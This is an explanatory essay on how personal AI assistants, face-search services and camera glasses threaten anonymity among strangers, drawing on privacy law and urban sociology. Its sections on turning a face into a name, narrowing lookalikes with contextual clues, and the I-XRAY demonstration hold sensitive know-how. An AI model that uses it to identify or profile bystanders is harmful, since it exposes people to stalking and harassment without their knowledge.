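# Personal AI assistants and anonymity between private individuals

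## What does it mean to be anonymous among strangers?

A person is anonymous among strangers when the people who can see them do not know their name or history and cannot easily learn them. People who live in cities spend much of the day this way, on pavements, in shops and on public transport, and sociologists have long treated this anonymity as part of what makes city life possible. It differs from hiding because onlookers can see the person but cannot connect the face to other information about them.

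That link is getting easier to make. A personal AI assistant is an AI model that works for one user, on a phone, glasses or another wearable, and can search, reason and store information. Together with face search and camera glasses, it gives a private individual (someone acting for themselves, not for a state, an employer or a company) abilities that used to require a hired investigator.

A woman on a commuter train is reading a paperback. Her hospital lanyard has flipped so that the name faces inwards, and she gets off at the same station every weekday. Forty people can see all this, and none of them knows who she is. A man two seats away is wearing camera glasses connected to an assistant. That makes her a bystander, meaning a person within range of someone else's device who did not choose to be. He could identify her, which means finding her name. He could profile her, which means gathering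 or inferring facts about her, such as her address, her job or how she votes. He could also remember her, which means keeping a searchable record of the encounter, so that a year later he can ask his glasses when he last saw her and what she was reading.

In ordinary life, a person can have one of these abilities without the others. A ticket inspector who reads the name on her season ticket has identified her, but has probably forgotten her by the next carriage. A passenger who notices her lanyard can guess that she works in a hospital without learning her name. Someone who has sat opposite her for six years remembers her but knows neither her name nor where she works. Each ability also makes the others easier. Knowing her name helps the man keep track of facts and sightings, and enough sightings (this station, that hospital, the early shift) can lead him to her name. The question is what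 changes when knowing a stranger takes almost no effort.

### Public, but hard to find

Little of what a stranger could learn about a woman is secret. Her address may be in a property register, her name on a staff page, and her face in photographs from a charity run. Until now, the effort of finding these details and putting them together has protected her. Lawyers call this protection practical obscurity.

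The phrase comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), a ruling about criminal records. At the time, the FBI held "rap sheets", which list a person's arrests, charges, convictions and time in prison, on more than 24 million people. A CBS correspondent asked for the sheet of Charles Medico, a businessman whose family company had won defence contracts, allegedly through a corrupt congressman. *Electronic Access to Information and the Privacy Paradox* (Davis, 2001) recounts that the FBI released its records on three of Medico's brothers, who were dead, but withheld his because he was alive. An appeals court sided with the journalists because it saw no privacy interest in a compilation of entries that anyone could get from the local agencies that had made them.

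The Supreme Court reversed that decision. Justice John Paul Stevens saw a "vast difference" between what a diligent searcher might find by visiting courthouses and police stations and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". Forty-seven states already placed substantial restrictions on summaries of a person's criminal history, even though the events in them were public record. The U.S. Department of Justice, which won the case, described its victory as strikingly broad in its bulletin *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly* (1989), because the Court had exempted rap sheets as a category and not just Medico's.

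Davis, a journalism professor, thought the ruling was a mistake. Taken literally, he argued, it makes a public document private merely because it is hard to find. He quotes a scenario from Harry Hammitt, a specialist in freedom-of-information law, in which a news organisation sends reporters to courthouses around the country, types up what they find and lets anyone in the newsroom look up a criminal history by name, all without legally invading anyone's privacy. Hammitt meant this to make the Court look inconsistent, but it also shows a gap in the law's protection of the woman on the train. The ruling concerned what a federal agency must release under the Freedom of Information Act, and it put no duty on a private person who assembles the same file. In 1989 people were protected mostly by the cost of sending reporters to courthouses, which an assistant searching online avoids.

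Later writers extended the idea well beyond court files. In *Obscurity*, a short essay by a law professor and a philosopher, Hartzog and Selinger (2013) argued that information is safe, to some degree, when it is hard to obtain or understand. A determined searcher will always get through, but the effort deters people who are less committed. Pseudonyms, privacy settings, pages that search engines cannot see, and remarks that only friends will understand all add to obscurity. In *The Case for Online Obscurity*, Hartzog and Stutzman (2013) complained that courts had largely ignored obscurity, although, according to Hartzog's summary of the article, internet users rely on it perhaps more than on anything else to protect their privacy.

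The essay's main example was a search tool that Facebook had just announced. The company stressed that it would show people only what they could already see. Hartzog and Selinger replied that new ways of searching can expose a person even when their privacy settings stay the same. Suppose a user never posts about politics but now and then "likes" a friend's cause. If the tool could sort friends by political interest, those likes would add up to a political identity, possibly a wrong one. Hartzog and Selinger also expected many of the resulting harms to be accidental, because well-meaning people search too.

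The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum had already described the same effect offline in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age* (1998), which follows a man through one April day. One person notices that he is tall and blond and is wearing chinos and a blue polo shirt. Another sees him buy three cases of wine, a third overhears him discussing his son with a schoolteacher, and a fourth sees him on a march for gay and lesbian rights. Each observer learns little, but the four sightings combined in one file would give a fair sketch of his life. She argues that people could ignore this risk because each onlooker knew only a few details and soon forgot them. She cites a detective novel in which a murder suspect says he was jogging in Central Park in front of hundreds of people at the time, but has no alibi because none of them noticed him.

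### Does information keep the rules of the place where it was shared?

Obscurity explains how a public fact can be protected, but not when someone who digs it up has done wrong. Nissenbaum answers this with contextual integrity, the idea that information carries the norms of the setting in which people shared it. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) proposed that gathering and passing on information must suit the context and obey its rules of distribution. Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* lists five elements needed to describe any flow of information: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the "transmission principle", meaning the terms on which it passes, such as confidentiality. Changing one of these can turn a harmless flow into a violation. In the standard illustration, which appears in *Bit by Bit*'s section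 on privacy, many patients would not mind their doctor sending their records to another doctor, but would mind very much if the doctor sold them to a marketing company.

A woman catches the 8.10 train every weekday. Her fellow commuters all know this, and she would not mind if they mentioned it. Then one of them tells her former partner, whom she moved house to get away from. The fact was never secret, and the subject and type of information are the same, but the recipient and the terms on which it is shared have changed.

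Contextual integrity works best where social rules are long established. Nissenbaum (2007) calls existing rules the crucial starting place and points to confidentiality in law and medicine. Railway passengers have unwritten rules about staring and eavesdropping, but hardly any yet about looking someone up by their face. The framework helps identify what the man in the glasses has changed, but someone could accept all of it and still expect the passengers' rules to adjust. Nissenbaum takes a firmer position in her 2004 article, arguing that public surveillance violates a right to privacy and amounts to injustice, even tyranny.

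The opposing view is that nothing shown in public can be private. Nissenbaum calls this the "knock-down" objection because it so regularly wins. On this view, if you walk through town in a red sweater, you cannot ask people to look away, forget it or keep quiet about it, and a law that made them do so would restrict their freedom over something trivial. *In the Privacy of Our Streets* (Véliz, 2018) quotes the photographer Nick Turpin, who applies the same reasoning to a couple who should not be kissing and says that if they do it in a public place, they risk being photographed. Véliz answers with the case of a man hit by a car, whose clothes the paramedics cut away in the street. People can see him, but few would say that this entitles them to photograph him.

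Anderson's *The Mythical Right to Obscurity* makes the legal case for the objection on practical grounds. She argues that scholars who want privacy in public overstate the harm of exposure and understate its benefits. In June 2010 a bystander in Seattle filmed a police officer punching a teenager during a stop for jaywalking. The clip had more than 1.7 million views by the following January, and the city reviewed its arrest tactics. Thirty years earlier the story would have reached few people beyond those who were there. Meanwhile prosecutors in at least five states had used wiretapping laws to charge people who filmed the police. Anderson concludes that the benefits of exposure outweigh the harms in all but a few special cases.

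Her example strongly supports filming officials at work, but it gives less support for looking up a passenger, who is not exercising public power over anyone. The sweater argument also has a gap, because it covers only what a person has actually shown. The woman on the train has shown a paperback, a lanyard and her face, but not her address. A defender can reply that the address is public elsewhere, but that is Hammitt's argument about the courthouses, which assumes that scattered records are no different from a compiled record.

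Véliz's account also shows where defenders of privacy disagree. She holds that people lose privacy only when somebody learns something about them. If a man finds a diary and leaves it unread, its owner has lost nothing. On the obscurity view, the woman is worse off as soon as the search becomes easy, whether or not anyone runs it, because the difficulty that kept idle people away is gone.

### Watched by peers, watched by a state

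Theories of privacy developed largely in response to concerns about government. Nissenbaum traces this to worries about state databases, such as a 1965 proposal for a Federal Data Center, and to the influence of Orwell's Big Brother. The proposed remedies are also suited to government. Hartzog and Selinger's *Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity* (2015) argues for limiting government surveillance by adding friction to the process, for instance through warrants. A warrant works because the police have to ask a judge, but the man on the train needs no one's permission to search for a stranger, and no inspector reviews his searches afterwards.

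There are also far more people like him, and their motives vary more. He may be curious, attracted to her, holding a grudge or worried for his own safety. Defenders of these tools can most easily justify the last of these motives. A state, unlike a fellow passenger, can imprison people, but it normally has to state a charge and allow an appeal. There is no appeal when other people punish someone through gossip, harassment or a message to an employer. In *Privacy, AI, and Tech Works Worth Your Attention*, Solove discusses a *New York Times* report of June 2026 on self-appointed predator hunters and warns that such vigilantes can destroy lives when they are wrong.

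Obscurity matters more against peers than against states because a police force could always afford to collect records from one courthouse after another, while the many people who are merely curious would not bother. Prices give some idea of how far this barrier has already dropped. *Brokered Abuse*, a 2024 book chapter, reports that Amy Boyer's stalker paid a data broker (a company that compiles and sells personal records) $30 for her home address and $109 for her work address. In 2013 another stalker bought a judge's home address for less than $2 and later fired at the house, narrowly missing him. *Brokering Safety* (Sharma, Kadri and Adler, 2026) describes abusers who find what they need with one search, a few clicks and a few dollars, even after the victim has moved and changed names.

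Those buyers already had a name to start from. Someone looking at a stranger in a carriage has only a face to go on, and the step from face to name used to be missing. Supplying it matters particularly between private people. Véliz writes that homes are often poor places for privacy, because neighbours snoop and family members judge, and that people go out into the crowd to get away from them. That crowd is a much poorer refuge if any neighbour in it can look anyone up.

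### Right names and wrong names

All this assumes that the glasses get the name right. Engineers use two figures to measure how often they do. Precision is the share of the system's identifications that are correct, and recall is the share of all targets that it correctly identifies.

Suppose 100 strangers pass in front of the man's glasses in a day, and the software offers names for 40 of them. If 36 of those names are right, precision is 36 out of 40, or 90 per cent, and recall is 36 out of 100, or 36 per cent. If he sets the software to offer names when it is less certain, it might offer 80, of which 60 are right. Recall then rises to 60 per cent, precision falls to 75 per cent, and the number of people given a wrong name rises from 4 to 20.

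Recall and precision matter to different people. Recall measures the share of the crowd that has lost its anonymity. Low precision harms people who are given someone else's name and, if a profile is attached, someone else's past. Official files have the same fault. The Supreme Court noted in 1989 that rap sheets sometimes contained information about other people with similar names. But the FBI let people obtain copies of their own rap sheets, whereas the 20 people whom the glasses misname do not know there is anything to request.

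## What does anonymity do for people who share a city?

The oldest answer in sociology is that anonymity protects people from the crowd and frees them from their neighbours. The German sociologist Georg Simmel gave it in a 1903 lecture in Dresden, ahead of an exhibition on how to run fast-growing cities. Later writers kept the idea but explained it by different mechanisms, which imply different outcomes for a city where strangers can look up one another's names and histories.

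### Reserve

Simmel argues in his lecture, newly translated by Boy (2020) in *'The metropolis and the life of spirit' by Georg Simmel*, that people notice change, which is constant on a city street and much less common in a small town. Small-town people also know almost everyone they meet and respond to each of them with some feeling. Anyone who did that for every passer-by in a large city would break down mentally, so city people learn to hold back. Boy calls this attitude aloofness, though the more familiar English word is reserve. Simmel thinks it explains why people may not recognise a neighbour who has lived next door for years. He suspects that it also hides a faint dislike, which an unwelcome touch could turn into hatred.

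The same distance also gives people freedom. Simmel argued that small groups survive by drawing firm boundaries and watching their members, and he described ancient city-states whose citizens kept each other under surveillance. As a group grows, it controls its members less, and they can move about, take up unusual work and become unlike one another. City people who move to a small town feel restricted. Simmel also saw a downside to this freedom, which is that people seldom feel as lonely as they do in a metropolitan crowd.

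The woman on the commuter train can ignore the man in camera glasses because she knows nothing about him except how he looks. If details such as a name, a job or a recent divorce appeared beside every face in the carriage, reserve would be harder on Simmel's account, because each passenger would give the others something to pity, envy or despise. People would have to try harder to ignore each other, or put up with the dislike Simmel described. They would also lose some freedom, since forty people who knew the woman worked at a hospital could hold her to their idea of how a hospital worker should behave.

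The claim about overloaded nerves has held up less well than the claim about freedom. Boy reports that later researchers drew from the lecture a hypothesis that crowding harms people psychologically, and that the evidence did not support it. Max Weber, writing nearly twenty years after Simmel, thought that the impersonality of cities depended on culture and did not simply come with urban life. An assistant could also do the filtering for its user and point out only the two passengers worth noticing. These objections don't affect the argument about freedom, which depends only on people knowing things about you and caring how you behave.

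In *Urbanism as a Way of Life*, the Chicago sociologist Wirth (1938) emphasized that city people depend on more people than villagers do, but less on any one of them, and see only part of each other's lives. He thought their reserve made them immune to the "personal claims and expectations of others". It freed them from the control of close-knit groups, but they also lost the sense of taking part in a shared life. He linked that loss to what Émile Durkheim called anomie, a condition in which social bonds and norms no longer guide people.

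If Wirth is right, profiling does harm by letting people who know one part of a person's life see the others. The conductor who checks the woman's ticket would learn that she is a nurse and could ask her to look at his knee. Her pharmacist would know how she votes. Even if neither meant any harm, she would face new claims from people to whom she now owes only a fare or the price of a prescription.

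### What a glance promises

In *Behavior in Public Places* (1963), Erving Goffman used the term civil inattention for the way strangers show reserve from moment to moment. As two strangers approach, each glances briefly at the other and then looks away. According to Everyday Sociology Blog (2011), each signals that they have noticed the other, do not want a longer encounter, and mean no harm. Staring breaks the rule, and so does looking through someone as if they were not there. Their eyes may meet, but "no 'recognition' is typically allowed" (Goffman, quoted in 1cademy's *Civil Inattention*).

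In communities of fewer than about 150 people, residents are expected to greet one another politely. Goffman called this threshold the "nod line", as Paulos and Goodman explain in *The Familiar Stranger*. In research from 1978, described in Slate, Clark McCauley and colleagues tested whether commuters would meet a stranger's eye. In Philadelphia 13 per cent did, against 31 per cent in suburban Bryn Mawr. McCauley's team attributed the difference to overload, though greater wariness among city people would produce much the same figures.

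Civil inattention is reassuring because when the man in the glasses looks away, the woman can assume he has finished with her. If his glasses have recorded her face and found her name, looking away misleads her, and she cannot tell. If enough people did this, she would have reason to distrust a glance from anyone wearing glasses, including the many who had looked nothing up. The man must also now either pretend not to know her name or use it and alarm her.

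People have always been able to look away from a stranger and go on thinking about her, but until recently they did not learn her address by doing so.

### Contact without entanglement

City people are much chattier in *The Death and Life of Great American Cities* (Jacobs, 1961). Jane Jacobs, a critic of the city planning of her day, saw her New York neighbours dealing with each other all the time and wanted to know how they avoided becoming entangled. Joe Cornacchia, who ran the delicatessen across the street, kept a drawer of a dozen or so keys that residents left for visiting friends. They trusted him to look after the keys and to take no interest in who was sleeping in whose flat. Bernie Jaffe, at the candy store, spent one ordinary morning seeing small children across the road, lending an umbrella and a dollar, minding parcels and comforting someone who had trouble at home. When Jacobs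 asked whether he ever introduced his customers to each other, he looked dismayed and said it would not be advisable.

These contacts stay light because each person decides how much the other will learn. Jacobs found the opposite on a street in Baltimore, where planners had widened the pavement and added trees and a play area but no shops. Mothers who brought their children there had to go into residents' houses to get warm, make a telephone call or use the bathroom. They came to share much of their private lives, so they became choosy about who joined in. They openly snubbed mothers of a different income, colour or education, and kept benches out of the park for fear of encouraging such people to stay. Jacobs concluded that where any contact requires a lot of sharing, people either pick companions like themselves or do without contact.

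If everyone's name and history were on display, every contact in a city would be more like the Baltimore kind. Chatting to the man beside you at the counter would mean showing him your income, your divorce and your politics, and seeing his. Jacobs's argument implies that some people would become entangled in the lives of those they met on the pavement, and others would give up such contact. People would also be more likely to live in neighbourhoods with others like themselves.

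The "eyes upon the street" that Jane Jacobs described can protect people without identifying them. From her window, she once saw a man trying to coax away a girl of eight or nine, who had gone rigid against a wall. Before Jacobs could decide what to do, the woman from the butcher's shop and the delicatessen owner had come out and stood on either side of him, and the locksmith, the fruit seller and the laundry owner were outside too. None of them knew who the girl was. An assistant with the right photographs might have told them in seconds that she was the man's daughter. If he had been a kidnapper, his name would have helped the police later, but somebody on the pavement would still have had to stop him.

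Jacobs did not admire anonymity for its own sake. In East Harlem she compared the two sides of a wide street, where residents had similar incomes and were of the same races. On the old side, full of shops and people loitering, adults kept the children under control. On the side with the new housing project, children turned a fire hydrant on passers-by, open windows and moving cars, and nobody dared to stop them. The adults did not know whose children these were, who would support an adult who stepped in, or whether someone would take revenge. With a face search, they could have learned only whose children they were.

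The streets Jacobs described depended on knowledge of "public character", meaning who was reliable, who was competent and who broke the law. People picked this up from the shops and the pavement, and thought it undignified to pry further. Face search ignores that boundary by returning a person's public reputation and private affairs together. A device that noted only that its owner had seen a man at the bakery every Tuesday would suit such a street better than one that looked up his name.

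### The familiar stranger

In 1970 the psychologist Stanley Milgram turned Simmel's and Wirth's ideas into a theory of overload. *The Psychological Interface between Individuals and the City* explains that he took the term from electrical engineering and computer science, and treated the city dweller as a system with more input than it can process. People cope by giving each input less time, ignoring whatever matters least and putting on an unfriendly face. A reader's summary, *Notes from a reading of Milgram's "the experience of living in cities"*, lists seven adaptations, one of which is shifting the burden onto the other party. An assistant would relieve overload by shifting the burden in this way. The man in the glasses would no longer have to work out who is worth his attention, but the woman would have to deal with whatever he does with the assistant's answer.

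Two years later Milgram described the "familiar stranger", someone a person sees regularly but never speaks to. His students had photographed commuters on a station platform during the morning rush. A week later they returned at the same hour, handed out the photographs and asked commuters to mark the faces they recognised and the people they spoke to. Paulos and Goodman report that 89 per cent recognised at least one person and that the average commuter recognised 4.0. The most widely recognised commuter was a woman who wore a miniskirt even in winter. CityLab's *Now We Can Actually Count and Track the 'Familiar Strangers'* (2013) calls the study rudimentary, which is fair, since it covered only one platform.

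Eric Paulos and Elizabeth Goodman, researchers at Intel, repeated the New York study in 2004 in a plaza in Berkeley, California. They photographed people eating lunch on the benches and people waiting for buses, then returned a week later with pictures of 63 people. They handed out 80 questionnaires and got 23 back. Of the respondents, 77.8 per cent recognised somebody, and they recognised 3.1 people on average, with a median of 2. The lunchtime group, who typically stayed for fifteen minutes, recognised 3.9 people, while the bus passengers, who stayed for five, recognised 2.3. With so few replies, the gap between the Berkeley and New York figures means little, and people who recognised nobody may have been less likely to return the form.

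Transit records don't depend on people replying. In *Understanding metropolitan patterns of daily encounters* (2013), Sun and colleagues used smart-card data from Singapore to identify passengers who repeatedly encountered one another. They plotted the number of familiar strangers for 1,626,040 people and traced the repeated meetings to the regularity of individual routines. The data show that two people were in the same place, but not whether either noticed the other, and Sun's team left open how many meetings should count as familiarity. The study covered far more people than Milgram's, but it measured their opportunities to recognize one another rather than recognition itself.

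So strangers in a city already remember each other to some extent, and the woman's fellow passengers may notice when she is missing. Paulos and Goodman, following Milgram, call this a real relationship in which both sides agree to ignore each other, without hostility. They add that two San Francisco commuters who had never spoken might well greet each other like friends if they met in Rome. A device's log of sightings, though, would be more precise than commuters' vague memories of each other.

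Paulos and Goodman took nine local residents on separate 45-minute walks and asked them to imagine a device that could sense familiar people nearby. The walkers valued it most where they felt unsafe, above all in a park. When they sketched designs, a kind of radar showing where others were came up six times. They liked being able to see the people around them this way but did not want to appear on other people's displays. One walker worried about what might happen in a crowd if the display revealed that she knew nobody there. The study was small and the device imaginary, but this preference is a serious problem for any defence of such technology that relies on users' enthusiasm, because nearly every user is also a bystander to other people's use.

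The researchers designed Jabberwocky, a small clip-on device, to respect this. It recorded the codes of similar devices as their owners passed and lit up to show how many familiar strangers were near. It displayed them as a group, without names, and kept no central file.

### Would the city become a village?

In *A World of Strangers*, Lofland (1973) argued that strangers manage to share a street because they know a good deal about each other. Lyn Lofland, an American sociologist, spent many hundreds of hours watching people in public places, chiefly in Ann Arbor, Detroit and San Francisco, and interviewed about fifty people. She distinguished "categoric" knowing, which comes from looking and places someone in a role such as student or police officer, from "personal" knowing, which includes at least a little of their biography. In pre-industrial cities, she argued, clothing and other marks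 on the body were the better guide, because all sorts of people used the same spaces. In modern cities dress can mislead, but places are more specialised, so you can learn more from where a person is. From the woman's lanyard and the early train, the other passengers already know enough to sit next to her in comfort.

Life in small settlements depends on people knowing one another personally. Lofland gives three reasons why this breaks down as settlements grow. A person can remember only a limited number of people, which she guessed to be three or four thousand. People's daily routines stop overlapping as jobs and social classes diverge. And there are always newcomers whom nobody has had time to get to know. She put the change from settlement to city at 8,000 to 10,000 inhabitants, a threshold she admitted was arbitrary. Face search would remove all three limits, since it doesn't depend on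 human memory, shared routines or time spent getting to know people. Lofland's theory therefore allows an objection to everything so far. If the limits on knowing people created anonymity, perhaps it was a side effect that societies can do without.

The objection has some historical support, since people clearly can live without anonymity and many have been content to. For most of the human past, Lofland writes, people lived among others who knew them, and a stranger's arrival was a notable event. By her account, some groups killed intruders and others feasted them. Australian Aboriginal groups worked out a newcomer's kinship to everyone in the camp before letting them in. In the southern mountains of the United States, men stopped ploughing to ask a traveller's name, business, income and wife's whereabouts.

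But the traveller heard the questions, so he could lie, refuse to answer or ask some of his own, and both sides learned a little about each other. The woman on the train would know nothing about the man who had looked her up. Lofland's example of such one-sided knowledge is the celebrity, whom thousands of people know personally but who doesn't know them. If everyone wore the glasses, the woman could look him up too, which would restore part of the balance.

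Identifying strangers would not restore the ties that made village knowledge useful. Jacobs observed that gossip and reputation control behaviour in small places when people know each other and word travels. Villagers also have a reason to forgive, because they will need one another's help next winter. Commuters have no such reason. Identification would give them something like the villagers' power to judge, but little of their stake in getting along. Simmel thought a modern person would find even village life unbearable.

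Lofland and Jacobs both loved cities, which affects how far to trust their accounts. In her preface, Lofland professed this love, called the indifference of cities "blessed" and recalled her small-town childhood without illusions. *I Am an Unashamed Cityphile* (2025), an article on how she made the book, takes its title from that preface and calls the book seminal. People who had left small towns gladly were bound to notice what anonymity gave them, while those who missed the closeness might have written a different account of city life.

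### Shelter for whom?

Anonymity also shelters people who do harm. Wirth quotes Aristotle, who wanted a city small enough for citizens to know each other's characters, because otherwise they would choose officials and judge lawsuits badly. Aristotle added that foreigners could pass as citizens in an overgrown city, "for who will find them out?" Wirth's answer was that large cities replace personal control with formal rules, symbolized by the clock and the traffic light. Jacobs's answer was shops, windows and people with a reason to be outside. Neither approach requires passers-by to know each other's names, though models of reputation, discussed in a later section, give some reason to think names would help.

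Loneliness is a harder objection to answer, because Simmel and Wirth both concede it. But visible names would not necessarily cure it. Mrs Kostritsky, who lived beside the Baltimore park, was in and out of her neighbours' lives all day and complained that she had lost the advantages of the city without gaining those of the suburbs. Levine reports in *The Kindness of Strangers* that people's willingness to help a stranger on the street differs considerably between cities around the world. If anonymity alone made people callous, cities full of strangers should differ much less.

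The most damaging objection is that many people never had the anonymity these writers describe. Simmel's city dweller passes through the crowd without attracting attention, but Carol Brooks Gardner, an American sociologist, showed in *Passing By* (1995) that women often cannot, because men they do not know comment on them, touch them or follow them. Men withhold the courtesy of civil inattention from women more often than from each other. Even people on the same subway line may experience being a stranger differently. *Subway diaries*, a study of teenage riders, found that some saw the role of passenger as engaging, some as detached and others as precarious.

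In *Dark Matters* (2015), Simone Browne, a scholar of Black studies, describes eighteenth-century New York laws that made enslaved Black and Indigenous people carry a lit lantern after dark unless a white person was with them. Other people could walk unseen at night, but these laws denied that to enslaved people as a means of control. Judging strangers by appearance, as Lofland describes, may make city life possible, but it also means that a Black man can attract suspicion on a street where nobody knows anything else about him.

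If he relied on identification, he would have to prove to passers-by that he belonged every time he went out, which his white neighbours would not have to do. They might stop treating him as an intruder if they could see that he was a dentist who lived at number 40, but a man with a conviction or no fixed address would be worse off than before. People also choose whom to look up, and those who already attract suspicion would probably be looked up most. In Browne's example, too, the people who had to make themselves visible were not accepted as a result.

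The argument is more direct for the women in Gardner's work. Gardner had written earlier about "access information", the details that would let a man find a woman again, and about the lies women tell strangers to protect it. When a man pesters a woman on a train, he has already denied her the courtesy of being ignored, but she may still be able to get off and disappear as long as he has no way to learn her name.

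## How can a stranger's face be turned into a name?

Software can link a photograph of a face to a name only by finding another photograph of the same person in a place that also gives the name, such as a staff page or the results of a charity run. To identify the woman on the train, the man in the camera glasses therefore needs a good picture of her, a large enough collection of other people's pictures, and a way to search it.

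### From picture to template to page

One program scans the camera image for faces and cuts them out. A second turns each cut-out into a face template, a list of usually several hundred numbers. Engineers train the second program on many photographs of many people, adjusting it until pictures of the same person give similar lists and pictures of different people give different ones.

Software commonly scores the similarity of two faces by multiplying the numbers in matching positions of their templates and adding up the results. Suppose templates had only three numbers, and the face of the woman on the train gave (0.6, 0.8, 0). Her picture from the charity run, where she was squinting into the sun, gives (0.48, 0.64, 0.6), and a picture of another woman gives (0.8, 0, 0.6). Compared with the face on the train, the charity run picture scores 0.80 and the other woman's picture scores 0.48.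 If the software counts anything above 0.7 as a match, it identifies the right woman. With a threshold of 0.9 it would miss her, and with 0.4 it would also match the other woman.

The software searches a set of known faces called its gallery. In contacts-only recognition, the gallery holds people the user already knows, and each template has a name attached, so a match identifies the person. In open-web face search, the gallery holds faces collected from public web pages, and a match leads only to a page. The next step is to work out which name belongs to the face, and the caption may list six people or nobody. This used to take a person time and patience, but a language model can now read the pages, pick out the likely name, and search under that name for an employer, an address or relatives. At that point the software is profiling the stranger as well as identifying them.

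### Five hundred faces or nine hundred million

The size of the gallery, the set of faces being searched, matters more than almost anything else. The false-match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that the software wrongly counts as a match. If that rate were one in a million, for example, searching 500 contacts would give 500 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.0005 expected wrong matches per search, or one in every 2,000 searches.

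PimEyes is the best-known face-search service for the open web. TRT World's *How a scarily accurate face recognition tool can cause privacy concerns* put its gallery at more than 900 million images in about 2022, and by October 2026 PimEyes was advertising more than 10 billion. At the same false-match rate of one in a million, a search of 900 million images gives 900 wrong matches.

| Gallery | Expected wrong matches per search, at 1 in a million | At 10 in a million |
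|---|---|---|
| 500 contacts | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
| 900 million images | 900 | 9,000 |
| 10 billion images | 10,000 | 100,000 |

If the woman's picture is among the 900 million and the software finds it, it will be one correct match among about 901. A service that identified all of them as her would be right about 0.1 per cent of the time. That is why open-web services return a ranked list of candidates instead of a name. Her own picture will probably be near the top, but you can't tell from the score alone whether the top result is her or the stranger who looks most like her.

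The man needs context to tell her from the lookalikes. If one person in 1,000 in the gallery lives near this railway line, that clue cuts the expected number of lookalikes from 900 to 0.9. If he also guesses from her lanyard that she works in a hospital, and one in 50 of the remaining lookalikes does, the figure falls to 0.018, and a match that fits both clues is almost certainly right. But if she has never appeared online and he knows only the railway line, he has no chance of finding her and about a 59 per cent chance of finding at least one local woman who resembles her. A language model working from the same clue could also identify the wrong woman and present the result convincingly.

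The calculations treat every comparison as independent, but real galleries contain siblings and twins, who make errors more likely. Galleries also contain several pictures of the same person, which helps because five pages with the same name are better evidence than one.

Face recognition also works better on bad pictures when the gallery is small. With 500 contacts, an engineer could loosen the false-match rate to one in 10,000 to recognise blurred or half-turned faces, and still expect only 0.05 wrong matches per search. Mistakes add up if the glasses check everyone. At a false-match rate of one in a million, a wearer who passes 100 strangers a day would get about 18 false alarms a year. But he would only greet a stranger as a friend, which would embarrass him and reveal nothing about her.

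Contacts-only recognition is less intrusive because it can return only a name the user already had. It still has to compute a template for every face it checks, including the woman's, so how intrusive it is depends a good deal on whether it then deletes the templates of faces it does not recognise.

### How often the software is wrong

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-recognition programs that developers submit. In its one-to-many tests, a program searches a gallery of photographs for one face. In 2018 the best program failed to find the right person in 0.2 per cent of searches of a gallery of 26.6 million photographs, compared with 4 per cent in 2014. Leading programs have since reduced the failure rate to about 0.1 per cent or lower.

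Those results come from good portraits, mostly police mugshots, in which people face the camera in even light. In NIST results from 2020, one leading program missed 0.1 per cent of people in good mugshots but 9.3 per cent in pictures taken "in the wild", where people may be looking away or partly in shadow. A frame of a train passenger captured by a pair of glasses is much more like the second kind. Even at that error rate, a program still finds about 91 per cent of the people who are in the gallery.

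Error rates also differ between demographic groups. In 2019 NIST tested 189 programs and found that, when comparing one photograph with another, many falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. In one-to-many searches, African American women had the highest rates of false matches. Some programs showed no measurable gap in these searches, and they were among the most accurate, so the problem is not built into the method. As the right-hand column of the table shows, a tenfold difference hardly matters in a contact list but adds thousands of wrong candidates to an open-web search. The software would more often attach other people's names and histories to members of groups with higher false match rates.

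### The search services

PimEyes sells subscriptions to anyone. The price was $29.99 a month in 2022, and its cheapest plan in October 2026 allowed up to 75 searches a day. The company presents the service as a way for people to find pictures of themselves online and ask for their removal. Few people need 75 searches a day for that, though the company also markets the service to lawyers, private investigators and security teams.

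Its home page advertises 99.5 per cent accuracy in one place and 98 per cent in another, without explaining what either figure measures. If both were recall figures, the second would mean missing four times as many people as the first.

PimEyes's account of its method is also hard to accept as it stands. In *Pimeyes’ new tool will be able to search billions of faces* (Biometric Update, 2025), its director, Giorgi Gobronidze, a professor of international relations in Tbilisi, described a team of 12 and said that PimEyes does not extract biometric identifiers. He said it instead stores and compares 3.5 billion "photographic indexes", based on features such as geometric shapes, colour, contrast and focal length. He argued that handling biometric data for billions of people would take a server that used as much energy as a small city.

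There are reasons to doubt the company's account. Colour, contrast and focal length change from one photograph to the next, so they are poor guides to whether two pictures show the same person, yet TRT World credited the service with recognising faces in profile and partly covered. The company's own home page also mentions "advanced face recognition technology". The energy argument is weak too. A template of 512 numbers takes up about two kilobytes, so templates for 3.5 billion pictures would fit on one large hard drive. Computing them would take far more hardware, but only once per picture. Whether the service uses biometric data matters to the company because European law treats such data more strictly than ordinary photographs.

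The UK's data-protection authority opened a case on PimEyes in 2022 and later dropped it. The authority in the German state of Baden-Württemberg began proceedings in 2021 but told Biometric Update that they were on hold. People can ask PimEyes to remove them from its results, but according to TRT World this covers only images already in the index, so they have to apply again when new ones appear.

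PimEyes has a director who gives interviews, but some facial recognition services would not say who owned them when Silverman (2025) sent questionnaires to nine for *How 9 facial recognition services handle images, disclose ownership, and more*. Three answered the questionnaire and a fourth replied by email. One had illustrated its customer testimonials with misleading photographs, and one operated from Iran. Someone who uploads a stranger's face to one of these sites may therefore be giving it to people neither of them can trace.

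### I-XRAY

In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, built I-XRAY, a system that carried out the whole process of turning a stranger's face into a name. It combined Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, which anyone could buy, with PimEyes and public databases. In their write-up, the students credited recent progress in language models for making the process automatic. 404 Media reported in *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses* that the students had built what big technology companies had refused to release.

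The system returned names, phone numbers, home addresses and relatives' names in less than two minutes, according to Biometric Update. The students tried it on people in public without their knowledge. *Your Glasses Shouldn’t Be Able to Dox Me* (Collins, 2026) describes how the students approached several of these people and confirmed the details in conversation without revealing how they had got them.

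One of these strangers was Kashif Hoda, whose side of the story Tatter, Vaitkus and colleagues tell in *Dox Glasses*. Hoda was boarding a train at Harvard Square when a young man said he recognised him and mentioned his work. The doors closed before Hoda could ask who the man was or how he recognised him. He found out a month later from a viral video. Unlike Lofland's mountain travellers, who heard the questions put to them, Hoda had no reason to be suspicious, because being recognised by someone who knows your work is ordinary and rather pleasant.

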